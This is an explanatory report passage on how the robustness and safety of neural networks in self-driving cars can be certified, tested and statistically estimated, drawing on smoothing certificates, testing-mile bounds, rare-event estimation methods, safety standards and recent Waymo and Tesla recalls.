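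Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of error. If 9,900 copies agree, the certifier uses an estimate of about 98.7% instead of 99%, because the sample may overstate p_A. This reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.11.

The 0.1% is the risk, for each image, that luck made the vote look more one-sided than it is, so that the stated radius is too large. It is not the share of attacks that succeed, because if the estimate of p_A is sound, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, and up to about 108 of them could have a false certificate. If all 10,000 copies agree, reducing the risk to one in a billion per frame shrinks the radius only from 1.60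 to 1.43. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since classifying 10,000 copies of every frame would take 300,000 runs of the network per second.

### Does random noise miss the dangerous directions here too?

Sutton and colleagues argue that algorithms which use noise to certify robustness may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, because random noise rarely points in the directions that lead to nearby errors. This is a serious objection to certifying the original network by sampling around an image. Their formula helps to show why it doesn't apply to the smoothed classifier.

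Their bound on the chance that noise of length r crosses a flat boundary at distance d, ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2), is tiny if r is only a few times d. But smoothing adds noise to every pixel value, so the total length of the noise is about σ√n, which is 27.7 for a CIFAR-10 image when σ is 0.5. With r = σ√n, the bound approaches

½ e^(−d²/2σ²)

which doesn't depend on n at all. If the boundary is 0.1 away, about 42% of the noisy copies cross it, and the close vote correctly produces a small radius. A small pocket of errors near the image could still escape the sample, but it would hold too few noisy copies to change the vote. The original network may have an adversarial example there and the smoothed one not. The guarantee is therefore lost if the car runs the original network once instead of taking the vote.

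The number of copies sampled still limits the radius. At the same 0.1% risk, certifying a radius of 4σ would require about 218,000 copies, all in agreement, and a radius of 5σ would require about 24 million. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it hides the picture. Covering every change of up to 4/255 per value in an ImageNet image would require a Euclidean radius of 6.1. To reach that radius with 10,000 copies in full agreement, σ would have to be 1.9, almost twice the range from black to white.

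The objection applies much more directly to *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a check on individual outputs for use in aircraft. The check makes small random changes to the input, counts how often the original network keeps its label, and flags the output for a human expert if the count is too low. *DEM* sets the threshold using genuine and attacked images, and the check can catch inputs that someone has already attacked. But a high count doesn't show that an attacker could not change the label, because the label isn't chosen by a vote over the changed inputs and no theorem links the count to the worst case.

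### How much accuracy researchers can certify

The table gives the best certified results in recent comparisons. Where a comparable figure exists, the last column shows an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, with its clean accuracy in brackets. The figures for 8/255 and Euclidean 0.5 are the top scores in Bunzel's comparison, and the other two are for AD-CERT's teacher networks.

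| Data and budget | Certified method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training, under attack (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 72.4% (88.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | SortNet (Lipschitz) | 54.8% | 40.4% | 75.3% (93.6%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 per value | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% | 33.2% (46.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.14 | LipNeXt (Lipschitz) | 92.7% | 81.7% | – |
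| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.28 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | SmoothAdv (smoothing) | 80.1% | 63.4% | 87.3% (95.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 1 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 75.2% | 46.6% | – |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 79% | 64% | – |

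At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is SortNet's 40.4%, a little over half of the best attack-based score of 75.3%. SortNet's figure is proven for the test images, whereas 75.3% is only an upper limit on the robust accuracy of a different, adversarially trained network. SortNet's clean accuracy is 54.8%, which would be too low for most uses. SortNet is an older design but still leads at this budget, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art".

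Progress has been faster for small Euclidean budgets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept the matrices orthogonal during training with little extra computation. This let them train networks with up to two billion weights, far more than most earlier Lipschitz networks had. On ImageNet, certified accuracy kept rising with network size. On CIFAR-10, the larger networks also needed generated training images. Without them, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell at the larger budgets.

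Smoothing does much better on ImageNet at a distance of 1. Hedayatnia and colleagues first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, then classify the result. Cleaning can change the picture in ways that mislead the classifier, so they searched for the noise that caused the highest classification loss and also trained the classifier on the resulting cleaned pictures. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. A Euclidean distance of 1 is also a very small change to an ImageNet picture. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step.

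### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one kind of change and one maximum size of change. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value therefore doesn't cover stickers, fog or one-pixel shifts that exceed that limit. Each new camera frame needs its own certificate.

A certificate also doesn't show that the network's original answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong throughout the surrounding region. A network that labelled every image "empty road" would get an unlimited certificate for each one. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only test images that the network classifies correctly, which requires knowing the correct labels. Nobody supplies those labels on the road, so a car could have a valid certificate for labelling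 an overturned lorry "bridge". Certified training therefore targets nearby errors and offers no guarantee against clustered ones.

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and this rounding can invalidate the guarantee. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents counterexamples for classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images.

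### Why perception has no complete specification

To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, engineers would have to state the following:

for every image x in P, f(x) reports a pedestrian

where P is the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian. No formula defines P. A formula that did would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the engineers could install it in place of the network. Local certificates get around this by starting from an image that a person has labelled and assuming that everything within the budget shows the same thing. That gives small islands of P, one around each labelled image, and says nothing about the pedestrians in between.

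In aircraft collision avoidance, a network's inputs can have a plain meaning, so researchers can state safety requirements precisely and try to prove them. ACAS Xu advises drones whether and how sharply to turn when another aircraft comes near. One version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. "Reluplex", a 2017 paper that introduced an early network verifier, defined safety requirements over ranges of these inputs. One requirement is that a network must never advise that the drone is clear of conflict when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. The verifier proved that all 42 networks to which this requirement applied satisfy it throughout that region.

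Such a proof covers all the infinitely many situations in the region, which no local certificate for a camera image can do. But it assumes that the five numbers are correct. If a camera and a perception network supplied the distance, the proof would not cover errors in that distance.

### Describing images with a second network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to replace the missing formula with a trained network. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left".

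1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right.
2. A small second network, the *characteriser*, learns to predict this label from the values in one of the main network's last layers.
3. A verifier looks for any combination of values in that layer for which the characteriser reports a right bend while the main network steers far left.
4. If there is none, the statement is proved for every image that the characteriser recognises as a right bend.

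The verifier examines only the last few layers, so it doesn't have to deal with millions of pixels. If it allowed every possible value in those layers, it would find counterexamples that correspond to no realistic image. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the search to the ranges that occurred in the training data, which came from one stretch of a German motorway. The proof holds only while the values computed in the car stay inside those ranges, so a run-time monitor has to check them.

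Under these conditions, they proved that the network never steers far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on one, and suspected that the cause was a flaw in the network itself. For some properties, the method failed at an earlier step. A characteriser for traffic in the next lane did barely better than chance, probably because the main network discards information it doesn't need for its output.

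The characteriser also makes mistakes. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it. The proof leaves out those images, so Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. When right bends are rare, this figure can overstate how well the proof covers them. If 5% of images show a right bend and the characteriser misses 2% of those, γ is 0.1% and the guarantee is 99.9%, but the proof covers only 98% of right-bend images. Engineers can estimate γ only by running the characteriser on labelled images, so the guarantee depends on a measured error rate.

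## Why is a low measured error rate not a safety guarantee?

A test score describes how one version of a network did on one set of inputs. To conclude from it that a car is safe, engineers need a longer argument:

1. The network made few or no dangerous errors in the test.
2. The test was large enough, and its trials independent enough, to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.
3. The car will meet the same mix of conditions as the test contained.
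4. The network in the car is the one the engineers tested, and they did not adjust it to pass that particular test.
5. A network that makes few dangerous errors causes few accidents.

Any of these steps can go wrong even when the measured error rate is very low. In the calculations below, a failure means an error, or a run of errors, that puts someone in danger.

### How many hours without a failure?

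Suppose that every hour of driving carries the same small probability p of a failure, whatever happened in the other hours. The chance of driving N hours without any failure is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If the failure rate p is 3/N per hour, the probability of running N hours without a failure is about e⁻³, or roughly 5%. A higher rate makes this less likely. After N hours with no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N per hour.

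Showing that a car has fewer than one failure in 10⁸ hours takes 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without a failure, or 34,000 years for a single car. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. The car also has to be much better than the target to have a fair chance of passing the failure-free test. A car with a true rate of exactly one failure in 10⁸ hours would fail the test 95% of the time, and a car four times better would still fail about half the time.

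Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

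*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) gives the best-known figures for cars. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. In 2013, driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
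|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is lower, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row has a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

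Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before selling or deploying the cars. A large fleet already in service could accumulate the miles much faster. At the same pace, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks and 11 billion in about five years. But matching the human death rate is a much looser target than one failure in 10⁸ hours. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or about 27 times as often. The miles driven over five years would also come from many versions of the software.

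### Misses that come together

At 10 frames a second, a network makes 36,000 inferences an hour. Suppose it misses an object in one frame per million, and that only three misses in a row are dangerous because the tracker can bridge shorter gaps. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the object in three given frames would be (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Such a run would occur about once in 28 trillion hours.

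But misses often come in runs, for example when low sun causes glare. Let c be the chance that another miss follows a miss. If the overall rate stays at one frame per million, the number of runs of three or more misses per hour is

36,000 × 10⁻⁶ × (1 − c) × c²

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average time between runs of three or more misses |
|---|---|
| One in a million (independent misses) | 28 trillion hours |
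| 0.1% | 28 million hours |
| 10% | 3,100 hours |
| 90% | 340 hours |

A test that only counts wrong frames would give the same result in all four cases. An engineer who assumed independence when c was 90% would underestimate the danger by a factor of 80 billion.

Dependence between frames also makes a test smaller than it looks. At 10 frames a second, three million frames without an error are 83 hours of video. If each scene lasts 10 seconds, the test contains 30,000 scenes, and the 3/N bound shows only that the network fails in fewer than one scene in 10,000. Applying the bound to frames would give an error rate below one in a million, but the frames within a scene are not independent. Even the scene-based bound is optimistic, because scenes from the same street on the same afternoon are not independent either.

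Adding a second network does not necessarily help. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft with three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about once in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about once in 100 hours.

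Testing can't easily show whether two programs fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But even at the higher rate, a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Butler and Finelli recount that John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Different perception networks also share errors, often misclassifying the same adversarial images and the same objects in unusual poses.

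Cars in one fleet usually run identical networks, so they share every weakness. This doesn't change the average number of failures per hour, but many failures can happen at once. A fleet might drive 10⁸ hours in dry cities without trouble, then encounter a kind of heavy snow that its network can't handle while thousands of its cars are on the road. The sample size for testing that weakness is the number of such snowfalls the fleet has driven through, regardless of how many cars it has.

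### When the road differs from the test

In the earlier example, 0.1% of the million images showed overturned vehicles, and the network got 60% of those wrong. If icy roads raised their share to 1%, the overall error rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.64%, even though the network had not changed.

A mild shift in the inputs does limited harm, because if no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can grow at most k-fold. This bound does not apply to inputs that the test could not have contained, such as a new type of vehicle or an unfamiliar road sign. An attacker produces the most extreme shift by choosing inputs that almost never occur by chance.

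*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers on the control and verification of machines such as cars and robots, and collected 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions behind them. A guarantee proved for a model carries over to the real machine only if its assumptions, such as the absence of distribution shift, hold there. The survey found that researchers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception vague and seldom state those about neural networks explicitly. It covers academic papers, so it doesn't show how carefully manufacturers record their assumptions.

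### Evidence after retraining

When engineers retrain a network to fix a fault, they get a new function, so test hours from the old network don't establish the new one's failure rate. If a fleet of 10,000 cars drove non-stop and received a new network every month, each version would accumulate about 7.3 million hours. Even with no failures, those hours would show only that the version fails less than once in 2.4 million hours, which is about a fortieth of the 10⁸-hour target.

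Some of the old evidence does carry over. An input that the new network gets wrong is either one that the old network also got wrong or one on which the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of inputs on which the networks disagree

Engineers can measure how often the old and new networks disagree on unlabelled recordings, which is far cheaper than a full test. But a useful repair has to change some answers, so some disagreement is inevitable, and people have to check each case to see which network was right. Recordings also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the new network had made the car behave differently.

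Reusing a test set can also make the measured error rate misleading. Suppose engineers study the 1,000 errors in a million test images, collect training pictures that resemble them, retrain the network and run the same test again. The measured error rate will fall more than the error rate on new images, because the engineers chose the training pictures to fix those particular errors. In the worst case, the network memorises the 1,000 corrections and scores 100% on the test, while its error rate on new images barely changes.

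Even if nobody trains on the test images, the score can mislead when it is used to choose the best version of a network. If 100 versions all have a true error rate of 0.1%, each will make about 10 errors on average in a test of 10,000 images, but the best one will typically make only three by luck. Its measured error rate will then be about a third of its true rate. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions share many of their errors. A fresh test set removes the bias, but each new one needs more labelling and more examples of rare failures.

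Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to try to predict a repaired program's reliability from its history of failures. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target. At 10 inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. There is even less reason to trust such a trend for a neural network, because retraining can introduce new errors while it removes old ones.

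### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Plain sampling gives almost no information about very rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a probability is far below 1/n, n samples will nearly always give an estimate of zero, whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Several methods produce failures more often than they would naturally occur, then adjust the estimate to correct for this.

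*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, instead of the real distribution p. It then weights each failure x by p(x)/q(x), so a failure that q makes a million times more likely counts as a millionth of a failure.

In the half-space example from the section on random tests, an error rate of one in a billion puts the flat boundary about 6 standard deviations from the centre. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion inputs to estimate this rate to within roughly 10%. If the tester shifts the Gaussian 6 standard deviations towards the boundary, about half of the inputs are errors, and about 700 inputs give the same precision.

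To do this, the tester has to know p and choose a q that covers every kind of failure. Suppose there is a second, equally likely error region 6 units away on the opposite side. The shifted samples would practically never reach it. The estimate would be half the true value, and the tester couldn't tell from the results that anything was missing.

*Multilevel splitting* moves towards the failures in stages, so the tester doesn't need to know where they are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it to estimate how often random changes to an input cause an error. For an image classifier, they defined s as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so the network is wrong when s reaches zero. With their usual settings, the method works as follows:

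1. Draw 10,000 random changes within the budget and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest values of s, and call the lowest value among them the level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.

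Every full round stands for a factor of 0.1, so nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 specified properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion samples and about 3 minutes for each property. On larger image classifiers, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

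The method works best when s rises gradually on the way to an error. If a small pocket of errors lies among confidently correct answers, nothing guides the samples towards it. Webb and colleagues also warn that an attacker may exploit errors too improbable for the method to detect. Their image experiments measured the effect of random changes to individual pictures, not how often a car will encounter a picture that its network gets wrong.

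### Accelerated driving tests

Researchers can test whole vehicles in fewer miles by making dangerous traffic situations more frequent. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. This greatly reduced the number of test miles without biasing the estimated failure rate. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, describes a later method that gets round the curse of rarity by training the simulated drivers only on the safety-critical moments in driving data. The method made tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speed-up would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

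The correction works only if the simulation's default frequencies are right. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as simulated ones do by default, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be too low by about the same factor, however many dangerous moments the test contains. Simulated traffic may also leave perception largely untested. A real camera can't see a virtual car, so the simulator must either generate realistic camera images or pass the car's position directly to the planner. The second option bypasses the detector, so the test can't show whether the detector would have missed the car.

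### Rare outputs of language models

Language models allow a cleaner test of these methods because researchers can specify the inputs exactly. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes experiments with small models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers generated eight kinds of artificial text by choosing every token independently from known probabilities. They estimated how often a model would output particular tokens whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, while the researchers used billions of runs to find the true probabilities.

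Importance sampling gave the best results. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find any input that triggers the output, so it could help when such inputs are too hard to find. One version splits the values inside the network into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so n samples give n² artificial ones. Like multiplying the probabilities of missed frames, this relies on an assumption of independence. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if one cause activates all 20.

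The ranking of the methods is not settled. In Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens. Earlier experiments had used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, to adjust all estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal values. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombining the two parts, but they varied more, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of internal values did not match the real one. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate, which is usually the preferable mistake for a safety decision.

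Researchers can also estimate probabilities without running any inputs through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, approximate how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. Their method's advantage over plain sampling grew as events became rarer. But they worked with Gaussian inputs and networks with random weights, and a trained network has much more structure that the approximation could fail to capture.

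None of these methods transfers directly to a car's camera, because nobody can write down the probability of every image it might receive. Engineers could use a simulator or an image generator instead. They would also know what each image was meant to show, which would partly make up for the missing specification of a pedestrian. But they would be measuring the failure rate on generated images. How close that was to the rate on real roads would depend on whether the generator produced rare scenes realistically and in the right proportions, and checking that requires data about the same rare scenes.

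### What safety standards require

The main standards for self-driving cars do not demand zero errors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector working as designed but missing a pedestrian in fog. It requires manufacturers to look for hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, reduce the risk and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a similar argument for the AI components of road vehicles.

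Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. They note that ISO 21448 never explicitly mentions deep neural networks and conclude that existing standards don't fully cover their weaknesses. They rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the accident. For cars that don't rely on a driver to take over, they give a misclassification caused by an attack the worst rating on the last criterion.

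A safety case can combine several modest claims to support a very low accident rate. Suppose a camera network makes a dangerous miss once in 100,000 hours, and a separate radar-based emergency brake fails to react one time in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in 100 million hours. By the 3/N bound, engineers could support these claims with 300,000 hours of driving and 3,000 braking trials, if neither test produced a failure.

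Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the brake is as reliable when the camera network fails as it was in the trials. If heavy rain impairs both, and the brake then fails one time in ten, there will be an accident every million hours. To rule this out, engineers need to test the brake in situations where the network fails. At one dangerous miss per 100,000 hours, collecting 3,000 such situations on the road would take 3 × 10⁸ hours, which is the amount of driving they were trying to avoid. They can stage such situations much sooner on a test track, but only the ones they have already thought of.

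## What have deployed vehicles shown about fixes and run-time checks?

Some failures on public roads have recurred after the manufacturer issued a fix, and run-time checks have warned too late or handed the decision to a person who got it wrong. In several of the best-documented cases, the car detected the hazard and then did the wrong thing, so the failure was not a misclassification. Still, Waymo's driverless taxis seem to injure people much less often than human drivers do.

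### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter from the Austin school district documenting 19 cases. In one, the taxi drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road.

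Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The cars were stopping for the buses, or had already stopped, but Waymo had also designed them not to block "priority vehicles", which include buses. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

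Perception had therefore worked correctly, and the fault was in prediction and planning. The rule about not blocking buses predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before, so an update to one component had exposed a flaw in another.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over not blocking it. A week later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, after it had updated all the cars.

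Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to this fault, but Austin alone had 19 cases, so some may have had other causes. The engineers also found the fault while investigating an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses, which suggests that a few cars were passing them before the increase. Correcting the priority rule would not necessarily prevent such cases.

### Did the repair work?

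In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the repair was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update.

That shows the update did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. About 13 school weeks had passed when Waymo finished the update, and roughly another 39 passed before NHTSA opened the query, excluding the summer holiday. If NHTSA collected incidents over that whole period and they occurred at a constant rate, about 75% would fall after the update. A share of 55% would mean the weekly rate had dropped by more than half, and a share of 90% would mean it had tripled. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based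 on the filing, notes that NHTSA marks the total count as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. However, not every incident leads to a citation. Waymo found the first known case of the original fault, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it.

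### When the car asked a person

One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up students. Its software then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

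The person made the decisive mistake. The car had stopped correctly, and its software had sent a doubtful case to a human, as a cautious designer would want. But this kind of check is only as reliable as the human's answer, and the software relied on a single "No", which was wrong. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

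Waymo's main defence is that its cars do better than people. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that none of the events had involved a collision and that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. He was confident that they were "superior to human drivers" around buses, and said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year.

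Human drivers commit far more violations, but they also meet far more buses, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter. If Waymo's cars met 2,000 school buses a week, the 12 citations came from about 14,000 encounters over seven weeks, or fewer than one per thousand. Waymo's safety board reviewed information about human rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes no figures. Peña's claim may well be right, but a parent would still have reason to want the remaining violations fixed.

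### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but drove in anyway, so the error was again in the response rather than in perception. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

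Waymo did not have a software repair ready, so in the interim it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive. Such restrictions are often the quickest way to make a failure less likely, because they change the inputs the car will encounter instead of the function that handles them. However, they depend on predicting where the water will be.

Construction zones led to a longer series of repairs. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after several had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. According to NHTSA, a car could enter a closed zone and keep driving at speed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In November, three of its cars entered the same active closure on a freeway near San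 Francisco. California then barred Waymo from all freeways in the state, noting that the new incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May. One would expect several cars to fail at the same closure, because the fleet shares the same software and weaknesses.

The public accounts of these cases don't separate perception from planning. NHTSA's description of the remedy covers both, since the new software must detect that a car is in a construction zone and avoid entering one.

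The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, where Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries and had not yet finished the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. A system that judges each moment separately would lose the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, but Waymo has not said that this was the cause.

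Regulators may also investigate whether a car drove cautiously enough when nothing suggests a detection error. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing what Waymo reported as minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove carefully enough for a school drop-off.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. Since Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, FSD has relied on cameras alone. Tesla therefore added a run-time monitor meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

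In March 2026, NHTSA opened a formal engineering analysis of this monitor, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect ordinary conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception had failed along with the monitor meant to check it.

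At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a driver needs about 3.6 seconds' warning, or 109 metres, to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle. The car travels 45 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and another 64 metres while braking hard at 7 m/s². If the warning comes later, braking can't prevent the collision, though it would still soften the impact.

Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. NHTSA says that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. News reports have put this more strongly, saying that the update would have affected only three. NHTSA also did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting.

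The monitor failed in all nine crashes, but crashes alone can't show how often it fails overall. If it warns a driver in time and the driver brakes, there is no crash to investigate, so a collection of crashes leaves out most of its successes. To estimate a miss rate, investigators need to know how often visibility was poor and what the monitor did each time. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for these counts for both the old and new monitors, along with the miles driven in each mode. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer several of the questions, including those about individual crashes and about changes meant to reduce false alarms.

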